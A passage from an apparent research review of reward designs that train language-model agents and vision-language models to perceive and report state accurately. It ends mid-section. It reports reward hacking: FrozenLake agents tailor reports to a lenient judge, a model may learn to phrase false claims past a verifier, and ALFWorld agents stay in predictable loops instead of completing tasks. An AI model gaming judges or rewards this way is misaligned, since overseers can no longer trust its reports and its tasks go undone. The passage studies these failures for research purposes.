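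Suppose the wrong report on turn two lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 points, and that γ is 1 and λ is 0.5. If the critic's estimates stay the same, the advantage falls by 0.5 on turn two and by 0.25 on turn one, and does not change on turn three. If the total reward were instead given at the end of the episode, the advantage at the last token of turn three would fall by the full 0.5.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

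Together, the accuracy reward and Bi-Level GAE raised the average from 0.76 to 0.82. Sokoban accounted for three-fifths of that gain. The drawing task has no changing world to describe, so it had no accuracy reward, and its gain of 0.01 can only come from Bi-Level GAE.

Wang and colleagues see the robot arm results as evidence that the full method generalises better, since both versions had similar success in training but the full method scored 0.97 in testing and the basic version 0.91. This evidence may be thin, because the scores for the individual robot skills are all multiples of one eighth, as they would be if each skill was tested in eight episodes. If so, the full method succeeded in 31 of 32 episodes and the basic version in 29.

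To separate the two changes, Wang and colleagues also trained agents with only one of them. The accuracy reward alone consistently beat the basic version, although the basic credit method limited its effect. Bi-Level GAE alone produced sizeable but inconsistent gains and sometimes made training unstable. Training was most stable with both. Comparing the accuracy reward alone with the basic version isolates the effect of the perception reward, but the results are training curves, so they don't show how much the reward alone improves performance on new test episodes.

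A further test suggests that the credit method can matter a great deal. For agents with free reasoning and no accuracy reward, adding Bi-Level GAE raised success from 0.39 to 0.62 on one task but left it at 0.43 on Sokoban. In the main comparison, the same kind of agent scored 0.57 on Sokoban. That difference of 0.14 is not far below the 0.18 that the full method gained there.

The gain on Sokoban also depended on the model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0.63 to 0.92, but InternVL3-2B went only from 0.36 to 0.39.

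Another group, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), later reran both versions in *Beyond Prediction*. They used the same 3-billion-parameter model on four of the tasks and averaged three runs on 128 test cases. The table compares their success rates with the original ones, and its averages weight the four tasks equally.

| Task | Original, basic | Original, full | Rerun, basic | Rerun, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
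| Sokoban | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| FrozenLake | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Navigation | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Robot arm | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The full method won on every task in both sets of experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Still, the basic version's average differs by about 0.24 between the two groups, far more than either group gained from the full method. The details of the setup evidently matter more than the change being tested. The rerun also changed the reward and the credit method together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

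### How agents gamed the judge

In FrozenLake, the agents learned to tailor their reports to the judge, regardless of the state. Early in training, their descriptions varied and mentioned particular holes and directions. Later, an agent predicted "The player will be at the position of the gift" (the gift marks the goal) on many boards, including one where the player ended the turn below and to the left of the gift. That prediction is likely to be accepted because the judge accepts any prediction once the player reaches the goal.

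Wang and colleagues saw more of this with Bi-Level GAE. Precise credit assignment also helps the model learn exactly which sentences earn the reward. FrozenLake was also among the tasks that improved least with the full method, gaining only 0.03.

Reports also became shorter and more repetitive on other tasks, both with and without the accuracy reward, so repetition alone doesn't prove that an agent is gaming the reward. An agent that needs only four directions may not need to vary its wording.

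As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had a language model convert each report into structured fields, which a program scored with F1. The program also kept a list of the agent's most frequent sentences. In Sokoban, it subtracted 0.1 from the reward if a report used one of those sentences and had an F1 below 0.7, so sufficiently accurate reports could reuse them without penalty.

### Giving the belief its own model

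In VAGEN, one model writes the reports and chooses the actions. Singh and colleagues separate the two jobs in Agent-BRACE, which trains two copies of one starting model. The belief model reads the goal, the previous belief and the new observation, then writes an updated list of claims with their certainty terms. The policy model reads the goal, that list and the latest observation, then chooses an action. The policy model doesn't see the full history, and it learns only from whether the agent wins. The perception reward can therefore improve its actions only by training the belief model to write a better list.

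The belief model's reward at each step is

R = format · (tracking + correctness + diversity + success) / 4

The format term acts as a gate, so a badly structured report earns nothing. Tracking is the score described earlier for including new facts and dropping outdated ones. For correctness, a judge checks each claim against the game's true state:

correctness = (correct claims + 0.5 · partly correct claims) / all checked claims

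A partly correct claim states a true fact with the wrong certainty term. Diversity rewards even use of the certainty terms. Success is γᵗ at step t if the agent goes on to win and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the judge checks ten claims and finds seven correct, two partly correct and one wrong. Correctness is then 0.8. If tracking is 0.675 and diversity is 0.5, the reward is 0.74 after a win (ignoring the discount) and 0.49 after a loss. The belief model therefore still gets about two-thirds as much reward for a good report in a lost game as it would after a win.

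Singh and colleagues trained agents on Quest, a text adventure in which the player finds keys, opens doors and collects an object. They tested the agents on harder Quest games and on two games new to them: Treasure, in which the player searches a maze, and Cooking, in which the player follows a recipe. Training games ended after 15 steps, but test games could last up to 100. The table gives the percentage of games won. The first four columns of figures are for Qwen3-4B, and the last is for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

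| Version | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average | Average, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 72.8 |
| Without tracking and correctness rewards | 72.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 | not reported |
| Belief model rewarded only for success | 59.5 | 64.5 | 58.5 | 60.8 | 71.3 |
| Belief model not trained by reinforcement learning | 77.5 | 57.0 | 35.5 | 56.7 | 51.3 |
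| One model acting directly from the history | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 58.3 |

The full agent clearly beats the model that acts directly, especially at the smaller size. However, the full agent has more than the new rewards. It also adds a second model, a compact memory and some initial training on reports from GPT 5.4 mini.

The second row is much more informative because it shows the effect of removing only the two rewards that depend on accurate reports. Without them, the average falls by 4.0 points. Out of 200 test games of each kind, the agent wins 32 fewer games of Quest, which it was trained on, and 18 fewer of Treasure, but 26 more of Cooking, which resembles Quest least.

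It is unclear why they did harm. The belief model may have learned to track what matters in Quest at the expense of what matters in a recipe. Alternatively, removing the two terms may have helped by giving the success and diversity rewards more influence, since training rescales the rewards within each group of attempts.

Removing the format and diversity terms as well lowers the score by another 14.5 points. Most of the total drop, from 79.3% to 60.8%, therefore appears only after removing these two terms, which don't measure accuracy. Singh and colleagues nonetheless present the whole drop as evidence for rewards that ground the belief in the true state.

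For the 3B model, training the belief model on wins alone raised the average from 51.3% to 71.3%, and all the other rewards together added only 1.5 points. Here too, the Cooking score was higher without those other rewards, at 63.0% compared with 58.5%. A belief model can evidently learn from final rewards alone to write useful reports when a separate policy depends on them.

Singh and colleagues repeated their main results over three runs, and the full 4B agent's scores had a standard deviation below one point. The untrained starting model's scores varied by similar amounts, so the runs may be repeated tests of one trained agent. If so, they don't show how much the results would change with retraining.

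### Asking which action caused a change

Besides rerunning VAGEN, Liu and colleagues propose retrospective world modelling, in which the agent also looks back. After each turn, it compares its last two state reports and scores every possible action, from −5 to 5, for how well that action would explain the change. Its reward is

(score of the action taken − highest score of any other action) / 10

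Suppose the agent moved right, and it scores up, down, left and right at −1, −5, 5 and −5. Its reward is (−5 − 5)/10 = −1. If the scores for left and right were swapped, its reward would be (5 − (−1))/10 = 0.6.

This reward measures consistency but doesn't check the reports against the simulator, so two false reports can earn a high score if they fit the action. For example, if a wall blocks the box an agent is pushing, the agent could still report that the box moved up, then correctly name "up" as the cause. The full version also uses VAGEN's judge, which can detect the false report.

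The reward also affects which actions the agent chooses. Pushing against a wall changes nothing, and several other actions might have had the same result, so an agent that accurately reports no change earns little reward. In Sokoban, over 95% of the retrospective agent's actions had a useful effect, while VAGEN's agent peaked at about 80%.

Retrospective agents outscored VAGEN's in both versions, by 0.76 to 0.56 without the judge and Bi-Level GAE and 0.81 to 0.71 with them. (These averages count each robot skill separately, so they differ from those in the table above.) It's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the reward. A summary of the setups lists the basic retrospective agent as having no consistency reward, but in the experiments that vary this reward, the standard agent has the same scores as the basic one, 0.58 on Sokoban and 0.75 on FrozenLake. The gain from 0.56 to 0.76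 could therefore come from the new report format alone or from the format and the reward together.

Varying the reward's weight is a better test because the format stays the same. On Sokoban, a weight of 0.05 gave almost no improvement over VAGEN, which suggests that looking back does little without much reward for it. The standard weight of 0.10 worked well. A weight of 0.50 cut success from 0.58 to 0.29, and the consistency reward reached its ceiling early. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent had become good at explaining changes but worse at finishing the task.

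The reward also did not help when the agent could look up the answer. When the agent could see its earlier actions while scoring the possible causes, success was 0.39 on Sokoban and 0.40 on FrozenLake, slightly below VAGEN. Hiding those actions raised success to 0.58 and 0.75. State reports have the same weakness, because an agent can earn a perception reward by copying a fact already written in the observation.

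### Rewarding wrong predictions

A reward for inaccurate predictions can also improve VAGEN's agents. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *WHAT YOU THINK IS WHAT YOU SEE*, introduce GLANCE, which sends the agent to places where its predictions fail. After the agent writes its prediction of the next state, a small network converts the model's internal representation of that prediction into the form used for images. The program compares the result p with the features v of the image that actually follows:

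error = ‖p − v‖²

Both vectors have length one, so the error is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The agent's reward is proportional to this error. Training adjusts the vision encoder and the small network to reduce the error, so the reward for visiting a place fades as the model learns to predict it. The reward faded too soon because the small network learned so quickly, so Li and colleagues reset the small network from time to time.

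Adding this method to basic VAGEN raised the average over the five tasks from 0.76 to 0.80, and the Sokoban score from 0.61 to 0.74. Adding it to the full version, which already rewards accurate reports, raised the average from 0.81 to 0.86.

Rewarding accuracy steers the agent toward states it can describe well, while rewarding error steers it toward states it can't yet predict. Both rewards raise scores, which suggests that some of the benefit may come from frequent feedback or wider exploration, whatever the feedback measures. GLANCE doesn't prove this, because it also trains the vision encoder directly on its errors, and this auxiliary prediction loss may account for much of the gain.

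### Judging whether a search is complete

Agents that search for documents need to know which parts of a question they have answered and which are still open. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking for a Catholic university, settled on the University of Pennsylvania, assumed it was Catholic and stopped searching.

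SARL adds a review after the agent's first answer. The same model rereads the whole attempt in a fresh context, lists the conditions in the question, notes which ones the retrieved documents settle, and judges whether the search is complete. If it judges the search incomplete, the agent receives the review as a message, searches further and answers again.

This review is a kind of state report, but the reward doesn't check whether it is true. With n reviews, the total reward is

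R = (final-answer reward) · 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5 · (assessment reward)

The assessment reward is 1 if the answer is right after the review, −0.1 if it stays wrong and −2 if a right answer becomes wrong. The table shows the total rewards when the first review leads to a new answer and the second accepts it, assuming the reward for a correct final answer is 1.

| First answer | Second answer | Final-answer part | Assessment part | Total |
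|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Right | Right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The first two rows have the same total so that the agent has no reason to give a wrong answer first and then correct it. An agent can learn this exploit when training rewards improvement between two reports.

SARL's reward is closer to the progress rewards described earlier than to a perception reward, because it measures whether a review was useful. Suppose a review correctly notes that the agent hasn't established when a university was founded, but the next search fails to find the date. SARL gives a small penalty. If the review instead names the wrong gap and the agent finds the right answer anyway, SARL gives the full reward. A perception reward would compare the list of open conditions with the documents, so it would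 reward the first review but not the second.

Lee and colleagues used SARL to train Qwen2.5-7B on 45,000 questions, then tested it on ten benchmarks without any reviews. It averaged 0.429, compared with 0.345 for the best rival search agent trained on the same questions. The gains were largest on questions that combine several facts. On 2WikiMultihopQA, for example, the score rose from 0.440 to 0.645. On Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough, SARL scored 0.508 and the best rival 0.515.

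Two of the methods compared with SARL also have the agent write reflections or judgements during the search. Both became unstable in training when the agent could take up to 32 turns, and one eventually searched less than once per question. SARL's lead over them is partly due to this failure. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the reflections, which make the transcript longer at every turn, while SARL keeps its reviews in a separate context.

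The SARL paper also compared three versions of the method during training. With reviews alone, performance peaked midway and then fell sharply. Reducing the final reward for each extra review made training more stable. Adding the assessment reward brought further improvement, and the agent made more than twice as many different searches as with reviews alone. The weight of the assessment reward also mattered. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the validation score reached 55.5 but fell to 42.6 by the end of training.

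Training with SARL seemed to improve the agent's view of its own search. Lee and colleagues found that the agent's reasoning showed more awareness of what was known and what was missing than its rivals' reasoning did, and that the agent retrieved more of the relevant documents. Better perception is therefore a plausible cause of the higher scores, even though the reward never measured it.

### Identifying an impostor

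In a social deduction game, the hidden state is another player's role. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a game based on *Among Us*, in which a crew has to identify an impostor. They trained crew members to predict who the impostor was from the discussion, and rewarded each message for how it changed other crew members' beliefs about this. Together, the two methods roughly doubled the crew's win rate compared with standard reinforcement learning.

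The prediction training is an auxiliary loss rather than a reward. The reward for messages depends on what other players come to believe, so it rewards persuasion as well as correct perception. The doubled win rate is stronger evidence for training agents on the hidden state in general than for rewarding them for their own reports.

### Which comparisons isolate the perception reward?

Only the VAGEN and Agent-BRACE comparisons change a reward for accurate state reports while keeping the rest of the method the same. In the VAGEN comparison, some of the judge's instructions reward success as well as accuracy. The Agent-BRACE comparison has proper test scores, but for only one model.

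| Comparison | Result | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| VAGEN, accuracy reward alone | Higher success in training | Only the perception reward |
| Agent-BRACE, tracking and correctness rewards added | 75.3% to 79.3% | Only the perception reward |
| VAGEN, free reasoning to both reports | 0.67 to 0.76 | The report format |
| VAGEN, basic to full | 0.76 to 0.82 | Perception reward and credit method |
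| Agent-BRACE, success reward alone to all belief rewards | 60.8% to 79.3% | Perception, diversity and format rewards |
| Retrospective world modelling, weight raised from 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.29 on Sokoban | Only the reward, which measures consistency |
| GLANCE added to basic VAGEN | 0.76 to 0.80 | Reward for prediction error and training of the vision encoder |
| SARL, assessment reward added | Higher validation scores | Only the reward, which measures whether a review helped |
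| Social deduction, compared with standard training | Win rate roughly doubled | Prediction training and reward for messages |

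## Do perception rewards improve reasoning about images?

Models that read images usually answer more questions correctly when training also rewards them for perceiving the image accurately. Average gains over ordinary GRPO are typically one to five percentage points, though part of the gain often comes from other training changes.

### Telling a misreading from bad reasoning

Suppose a diagram marks one side of a triangle as 6, and a model gives the wrong area. Anyone who can see the diagram can tell from the model's written work whether it misread the side as 8 or read it correctly and then reasoned badly by using the wrong formula. When an agent fails after many turns, the cause may instead be bad luck, missing evidence or a poor earlier action. Image questions mostly rule out these causes because the model has all the evidence from the start.

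*Lost in Perception* (2026) defines perception as identifying the objects in a diagram, their arrangement and the principles it depicts, and reasoning as combining these into an answer. When a misreading leads to a false explanation and then a wrong number, the paper counts all three as perception errors. People can apply this kind of distinction fairly consistently. When Yoon and colleagues had two experts label 100 reasoning steps as perception or not, the experts' agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

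*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures perception and reasoning separately. A program draws Sudoku grids, or graphs whose linked nodes must be given different colours. The model transcribes the picture, then solves the puzzle. Perception accuracy is the share of transcriptions that exactly match the program's record. To measure reasoning alone, the researchers replace the model's transcription with the correct one and let the model continue.

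After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model transcribed 22.6% of the graphs exactly and coloured 18.8% correctly. With correct transcriptions, it coloured 31.0% correctly. Misreading therefore lowered its score by about 12 points, but even with perfect reading it would have left more than two-thirds of the puzzles unsolved.

### What final rewards teach a model to see

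Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, found that GRPO training on final answers substantially reduced a Qwen model's reasoning errors on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, but hardly changed its perception errors. *Seeing with You* (2026) reports a similar result on the same test, where GRPO reduced perception errors by 7.6%, compared with 39.2% for a method that trained perception and reasoning with separate signals.

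Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the final reward, which gives no credit for a correct reading of the image if the reasoning after it fails. Across their four combinations of model and puzzle, this reward had a correlation of 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception.

Transcriptions also made up only about 2% of the text, so the researchers gave those tokens more weight in the update. Raising their share of the weight to half reduced perception accuracy on the graphs from 22.6% to 2.2%. The tokens' reward still depended on the final answer, so the extra weight probably amplified a poor signal. The model still coloured 13.2% of the graphs correctly, so it must have solved at least 11% of the graphs from a faulty transcription. This can happen when the transcription misses a link between two nodes that get different colours anyway.

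Some benchmark questions barely require the picture. When *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) removed the visual content from six benchmarks, a GRPO-trained model's accuracy fell only from 62.0% to 58.3%, so a higher score on such tests is weak evidence of better perception.

Final rewards can still greatly improve performance on questions that mainly require looking. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, largely on questions about finding objects in pictures. The model's score on V*, a test of finding small objects in detailed photographs, rose from 60.7% to 80.1% without any perception reward.

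### PEARL: testing perception before reasoning

Zhang and colleagues' method, PEARL, gives each training problem a checklist of short questions about its image. GPT-4.1 writes the questions from the problem and its answer. Some ask for a label or a count, and others require a one-step calculation or work backwards from the answer. The checklist therefore includes a little reasoning, but a program can check the replies.

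At each training step, the model makes five attempts at the checklist, without writing out any reasoning, and five at the problem. Each checklist attempt scores the share of questions it gets right. Let P be the average of these scores. If P is zero, PEARL skips the problem. Otherwise it changes the advantage of each attempt at the problem to

A′ = A · min(P, 0.5)

It also applies GRPO to the checklist answers themselves, with a weight of 0.1.

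Zhang and colleagues describe P as a gate that stops the model from learning to reason from false premises, but one correct answer is enough to open it. If the checklist has four questions, the five attempts give 20 answers, so a single correct answer makes P equal to 0.05 and the model learns from the problem at only a twentieth of the usual strength. With ten or more correct answers, it learns at half strength.

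P also describes how well the model reads the image in general and doesn't depend on what the model wrote in a particular solution. If the model reads the diagram correctly in one attempt, and in another misreads it but reaches the right answer by luck, both attempts receive the same advantage.

The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic, in percent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | PEARL |
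|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.8 | 34.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.6 | 54.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

PEARL beat GRPO in every comparison, though its lead shrank from 5.0 points on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.4 points on the largest. At 3 billion parameters, a version of PAPO, which trains perception without a checklist, scored 39.2%, nearly matching PEARL.

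Only part of the gain comes from the perception reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the checklist reward to GRPO raised the average from 44.2% to 45.8%. Changing which groups of attempts to keep, and removing a penalty for drifting from the original model, raised it to 46.7%. The gate and the scaled advantages raised it to 47.9%.

In a separate test, the average was 44.8% when the checklist reward had a weight of 0, 47.9% at 0.1, and 45.2% at 1. If that test left the rest of PEARL unchanged, the gate had little effect without the reward.

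Zhang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on geometry checklists alone, with no reward for solving problems. Its average score rose from 40.1% to 42.4%, compared with 43.0% when they rewarded only solutions and 45.4% with PEARL. On WeMath, checklist training did better than solution training, 46.8% to 44.5%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained only 1.0 point from checklists, compared with 3.5 from solutions.

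PEARL's average fell from 47.9% to 45.5% when GPT-4.1's short checklists were replaced with longer ones based on a detailed description of each image. The short checklists stayed closer to the facts that each problem required.

### Perceval: penalising false claims

PEARL tests perception separately from the solution, but Min and colleagues trained a model called Perceval to check the solution itself. Perceval receives the image, the question and the response, compares each claim about the image with the image itself, and lists the exact passages that are wrong. To create its training data, they collected responses from a Qwen model, mostly to visual search questions, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the errors.

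A program finds the listed passages in the response and adjusts the advantage of their tokens:

A′ₜ = A − α · mₜ · |A|

Here A is the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage, mₜ is 1 for a token in a false passage and 0 for any other, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With the standard α of 0.1, a token in a false passage gets an advantage of 0.9 if A is 1, and −1.1 if A is −1.

When the final answer is right, training therefore still reinforces false claims, only 10% less than the rest of the response. It also discourages true claims in failed attempts as strongly as before. When every attempt in a group fails, A and the penalty are both zero, so Perceval can't help with problems the model never solves.

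*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where a model makes true claims about an image but answers the question wrongly. A second model, which can't see the image, receives the first model's description of it. If the second model can answer the question from the description alone, training reduces the penalty on the description.

The next table compares Perceval with ordinary GRPO on six of the eight benchmarks that Min and colleagues used. Perceval gained 0.5 to 1.8 points on the other two.

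| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (finding small objects) | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK (basic visual skills) | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MATH-Vision (competition problems) | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| MathVista (mixed mathematics) | 65.1 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

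Most scores rose, but some of the differences amount to very few questions. V* has 191 images, so the smaller model's gain there is six images and the larger model's is four. The MATH-Vision scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 304. If that is how many problems were tested, each gain is nine problems.

Min and colleagues used Perceval only on perception questions and trained on mathematics with ordinary GRPO. They conclude from the mathematics results that better perception carried over to reasoning. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly the gains on MATH-Vision, since scores on MathVista barely changed.

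The penalty works only within a narrow range. With α at 0.3, the smaller model's V* score fell to 78.5%, below ordinary GRPO. Min and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty also punishes harmless words inside the false passages. In the same test, the standard setting scored 85.0% on ChartQA, compared with 86.5% in the main results, so differences of about a point may mean little.

Min and colleagues also checked whether the model was learning to get errors past Perceval. The share of responses with a flagged claim fell early in training and then levelled off, which they interpreted as a sign of real improvement. But the share could follow the same pattern if the model had learned to phrase its errors in ways Perceval misses. Having people check a sample of unflagged claims would be a better test.

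### Isolating the perception reward

Wu and colleagues' puzzles provide the cleanest reward, because a program can compare each transcription with the exact original. They used

reward = α · (1 if the transcription is exact) + (1 − α) · (1 if the solution is correct)

where α is now the weight on perception. At the best weight, final accuracy rose by up to 6.0 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. With another model's judgement in place of the exact record, the best result was a gain of 2.2 points, and on three benchmarks of real images the gains were at most 1.3.

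*VIDEOP2R* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write an observation of a video, then its reasoning and answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges whether the observation is enough to support the correct answer. Training applies the judge's reward to the observation tokens and the answer reward to the rest, with a separate advantage for each. The table gives average accuracy on seven video benchmarks.

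| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9 |
| Worked examples only | 55.6 |
| Examples, then answer reward on all tokens | 56.4 |
| Examples, then both rewards on all tokens | 57.4 |
| Examples, then each reward on its own tokens | 58.7 |

The paper reports 56.4% without the perception reward, a loss of 2.3 points. But that row has the same scores as ordinary GRPO, which also applies the answer reward to the observation. Adding the perception reward without changing which tokens receive credit raised the result by 1.0 point, and separating the rewards raised it by another 1.3.

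The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the observation, but not the video, so it can check whether the observation would support the answer but not whether the observation is true. A model that guesses the answer and invents matching details could therefore earn the perception reward.

*Artemis* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using labelled photographs. Before answering, the model lists objects and draws a box around each. A program compares the labels and boxes with existing annotations, giving 80% of the weight to the object the question is about. The researchers added this to an existing reward for correct final answers on two tasks: finding a described object and detecting all objects.

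On these familiar tasks, the scores rose by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. On MATHGLANCE, a diagram-reading test in mathematics that the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.3%. Rewarding intermediate perception may help most when a model faces new kinds of image. But when training covered only the first task, the same reward raised the MATHGLANCE score by just 1.1 points.

### When better perception did not bring better answers

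*PaLMR* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter gate than PEARL's. A judge uses a written description of the image to compare each solution with a reference solution. A solution receives no reward unless it is more faithful to the image than the reference, even if its answer is right. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method raised the score from 66.7% with GRPO to 70.9% on HallusionBench, which tests whether models are misled about what a picture shows. Accuracy on MathVista fell from 74.1% to 73.8%.

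The benefit largely disappeared on the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 75.2% on HallusionBench with PaLMR and 75.3% with GRPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reference solutions, which a weaker model had written. As Qwen3-VL-8B surpassed those solutions, the judge could no longer tell the model's good image readings from its bad ones.

PEARL's checklist-only training improved the 7-billion-parameter model's average but lowered accuracy on MathVerse, a set of problems presented entirely as images, from 41.1% to 39.2%. This suggests that models trained to read diagrams still need training in solving the problems.

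Wu and colleagues found that giving more weight to perception improved transcription but weakened the gains in reasoning. Final accuracy was highest with some perception reward in most of their four settings, but in at least one, the reward did not help the model solve more puzzles.

Perception and accuracy can both improve without one causing the other. *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) used two judge models to check 300 responses per training method. Both judges found fewer visual errors after training with the paper's method than after GRPO, but the paper cautions that this does not show that better perception caused the method's higher accuracy.

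### What carries over to agents

Agents face the same credit assignment problem. Over many turns, more things besides perception can affect the outcome, so the final reward may be an even weaker indicator of whether the agent perceived the state correctly. The advice to score perception of facts that matter for the task, and to give that score a modest weight, plausibly applies to agents too.

But a single picture contains nearly everything the model needs and doesn't change in response to what the model writes, so the right reading stays the same throughout the attempt. The right report for the repair agent depends on what it has inspected so far. Sometimes the best possible answer is that C and D are equally likely to be faulty, so a checklist that accepts only the faulty machine would reward guessing.

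The image experiments also can't show whether a perception reward leads an agent to seek better evidence, avoid situations that are hard to describe, or prolong the task to collect more rewards. They don't test whether an agent can keep its understanding of the current state up to date, either. A video changes over time, but the model doesn't influence what happens in it. VAGEN's tasks come closer to testing these things because each move changes the next image.

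Wu and colleagues' substitution test would also be useful for agents. An experimenter could replace the agent's state report with a correct one and measure how much more often the agent succeeds. If some facts are hidden, the replacement should be the exact posterior. Supplying the true state would give the agent information that could not be inferred from the evidence, so the test would overstate how much perception errors reduce its success.

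## When does a perception reward add nothing or do harm?

A perception reward can ruin an agent's training if the algorithm magnifies small differences in the score and the agent can raise its score without doing the task. In milder cases, scoring intermediate steps makes little difference or slightly lowers performance. Some agents improve a great deal from final rewards alone, or from step-by-step rewards that don't score perception.

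### Perfect predictions and no successes

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes agents that learned to predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. The study consists of 74 training runs, three of them unfinished. Wang recorded predictions about the runs in a public file before they ended, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results afterwards.

Most of the runs used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has 50 steps to do a household chore, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent predicted three features of the next observation: its location, whether any objects would be visible, and the state of a container. A program checked the prediction and gave the reward

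r = λ · (current prediction score − previous prediction score)

The scores ranged from 0 to 1, and λ was 0.1. The intermediate scores cancel over an episode, so these rewards could total at most 0.1, while completing the task earned 10. The rewards resemble potential-based shaping, but they aren't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged because the score depends on the agent's own predictions.

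The table shows the percentage of 140 games that Qwen3 models of three sizes completed after training.

| Model size | Ordinary GRPO | With prediction reward | Training step at which success first reached zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9 | 0.0 | 30 |
| 4 billion | 42.9 | 0.7 | 85 |
| 8 billion | 45.0 | 0.0 | 65 |

The two larger models improved at first. The largest reached 40.6% at step 20, but never beat ordinary GRPO's final result. By the end, agents of all three sizes predicted every feature correctly, but used all 50 steps and completed almost no tasks.

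A replay of 12 episodes shows how the smallest model achieved this. It visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, while a healthy agent of the same size visited 4.6. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for the healthy agent. An agent that keeps repeating one action in one place can easily predict what it will see next. It also made far fewer invalid actions than the healthy agent, so a designer who checked only its predictions and formatting would have thought it was doing well.

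The paper's title refers to an old puzzle. If the brain tries to minimise surprise, as some theories hold, why don't people stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens?

### How a tiny reward took over

Suppose that four attempts all fail the task, and that their prediction scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With a coefficient of λ, their rewards are 0, 0, λ and λ. The mean is λ/2 and the standard deviation is also λ/2, so GRPO's advantages are

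(0 − λ/2) / (λ/2) = −1 for the first two attempts

(λ − λ/2) / (λ/2) = +1 for the last two

The coefficient cancels, so training encourages the accurate predictions as strongly as it would encourage successes in a group where half the attempts succeed.

The next table uses λ = 0.1 and compares this group with one in which the first attempt succeeds and earns 10. It also shows the advantages when the algorithm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

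| Attempt | Prediction score | All fail, GRPO | All fail, no division | First succeeds, GRPO | First succeeds, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.05 | +1.73 | +7.45 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.59 | −2.55 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 | +0.05 | −0.57 | −2.45 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | +0.05 | −0.57 | −2.45 |

When all four attempts fail, the predictions determine the whole GRPO update, but when one succeeds, the difference between good and bad predictions barely affects it. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a success would always affect the update far more than a prediction.

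This example simplifies the real training, in which agents received a reward at every step and the algorithm normalised up to 200 steps from four attempts together. The coefficient still cancels, but one unusual step among 200 can have an advantage of about 14, compared with a maximum of 1.5 in a group of four. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. The cap on the episode's total gave no protection because the algorithm normalised individual steps, not totals.

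Experiments confirmed that a smaller coefficient λ doesn't help. At 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three agents ended with success rates of 1% or less. Larger groups didn't help either. The success rate fell to zero at step 85 with groups of 4, step 135 with groups of 8, and step 80 with groups of 16.

The coefficient cancels only while the prediction scores account for most of the variation. Agents lost 0.1 for an invalid action, and the algorithm magnified that penalty too. But agents trained with the penalty and no prediction reward never collapsed, so the penalty alone can't explain the failure.

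Groups without a success push the agent towards predictable situations, where it completes fewer tasks, which produces more groups without a success. In two runs where Wang tracked this directly, the share of such groups rose to 100% as the agent's success fell to zero. In healthy runs, the share fell to about 25%.

### What prevented the collapse

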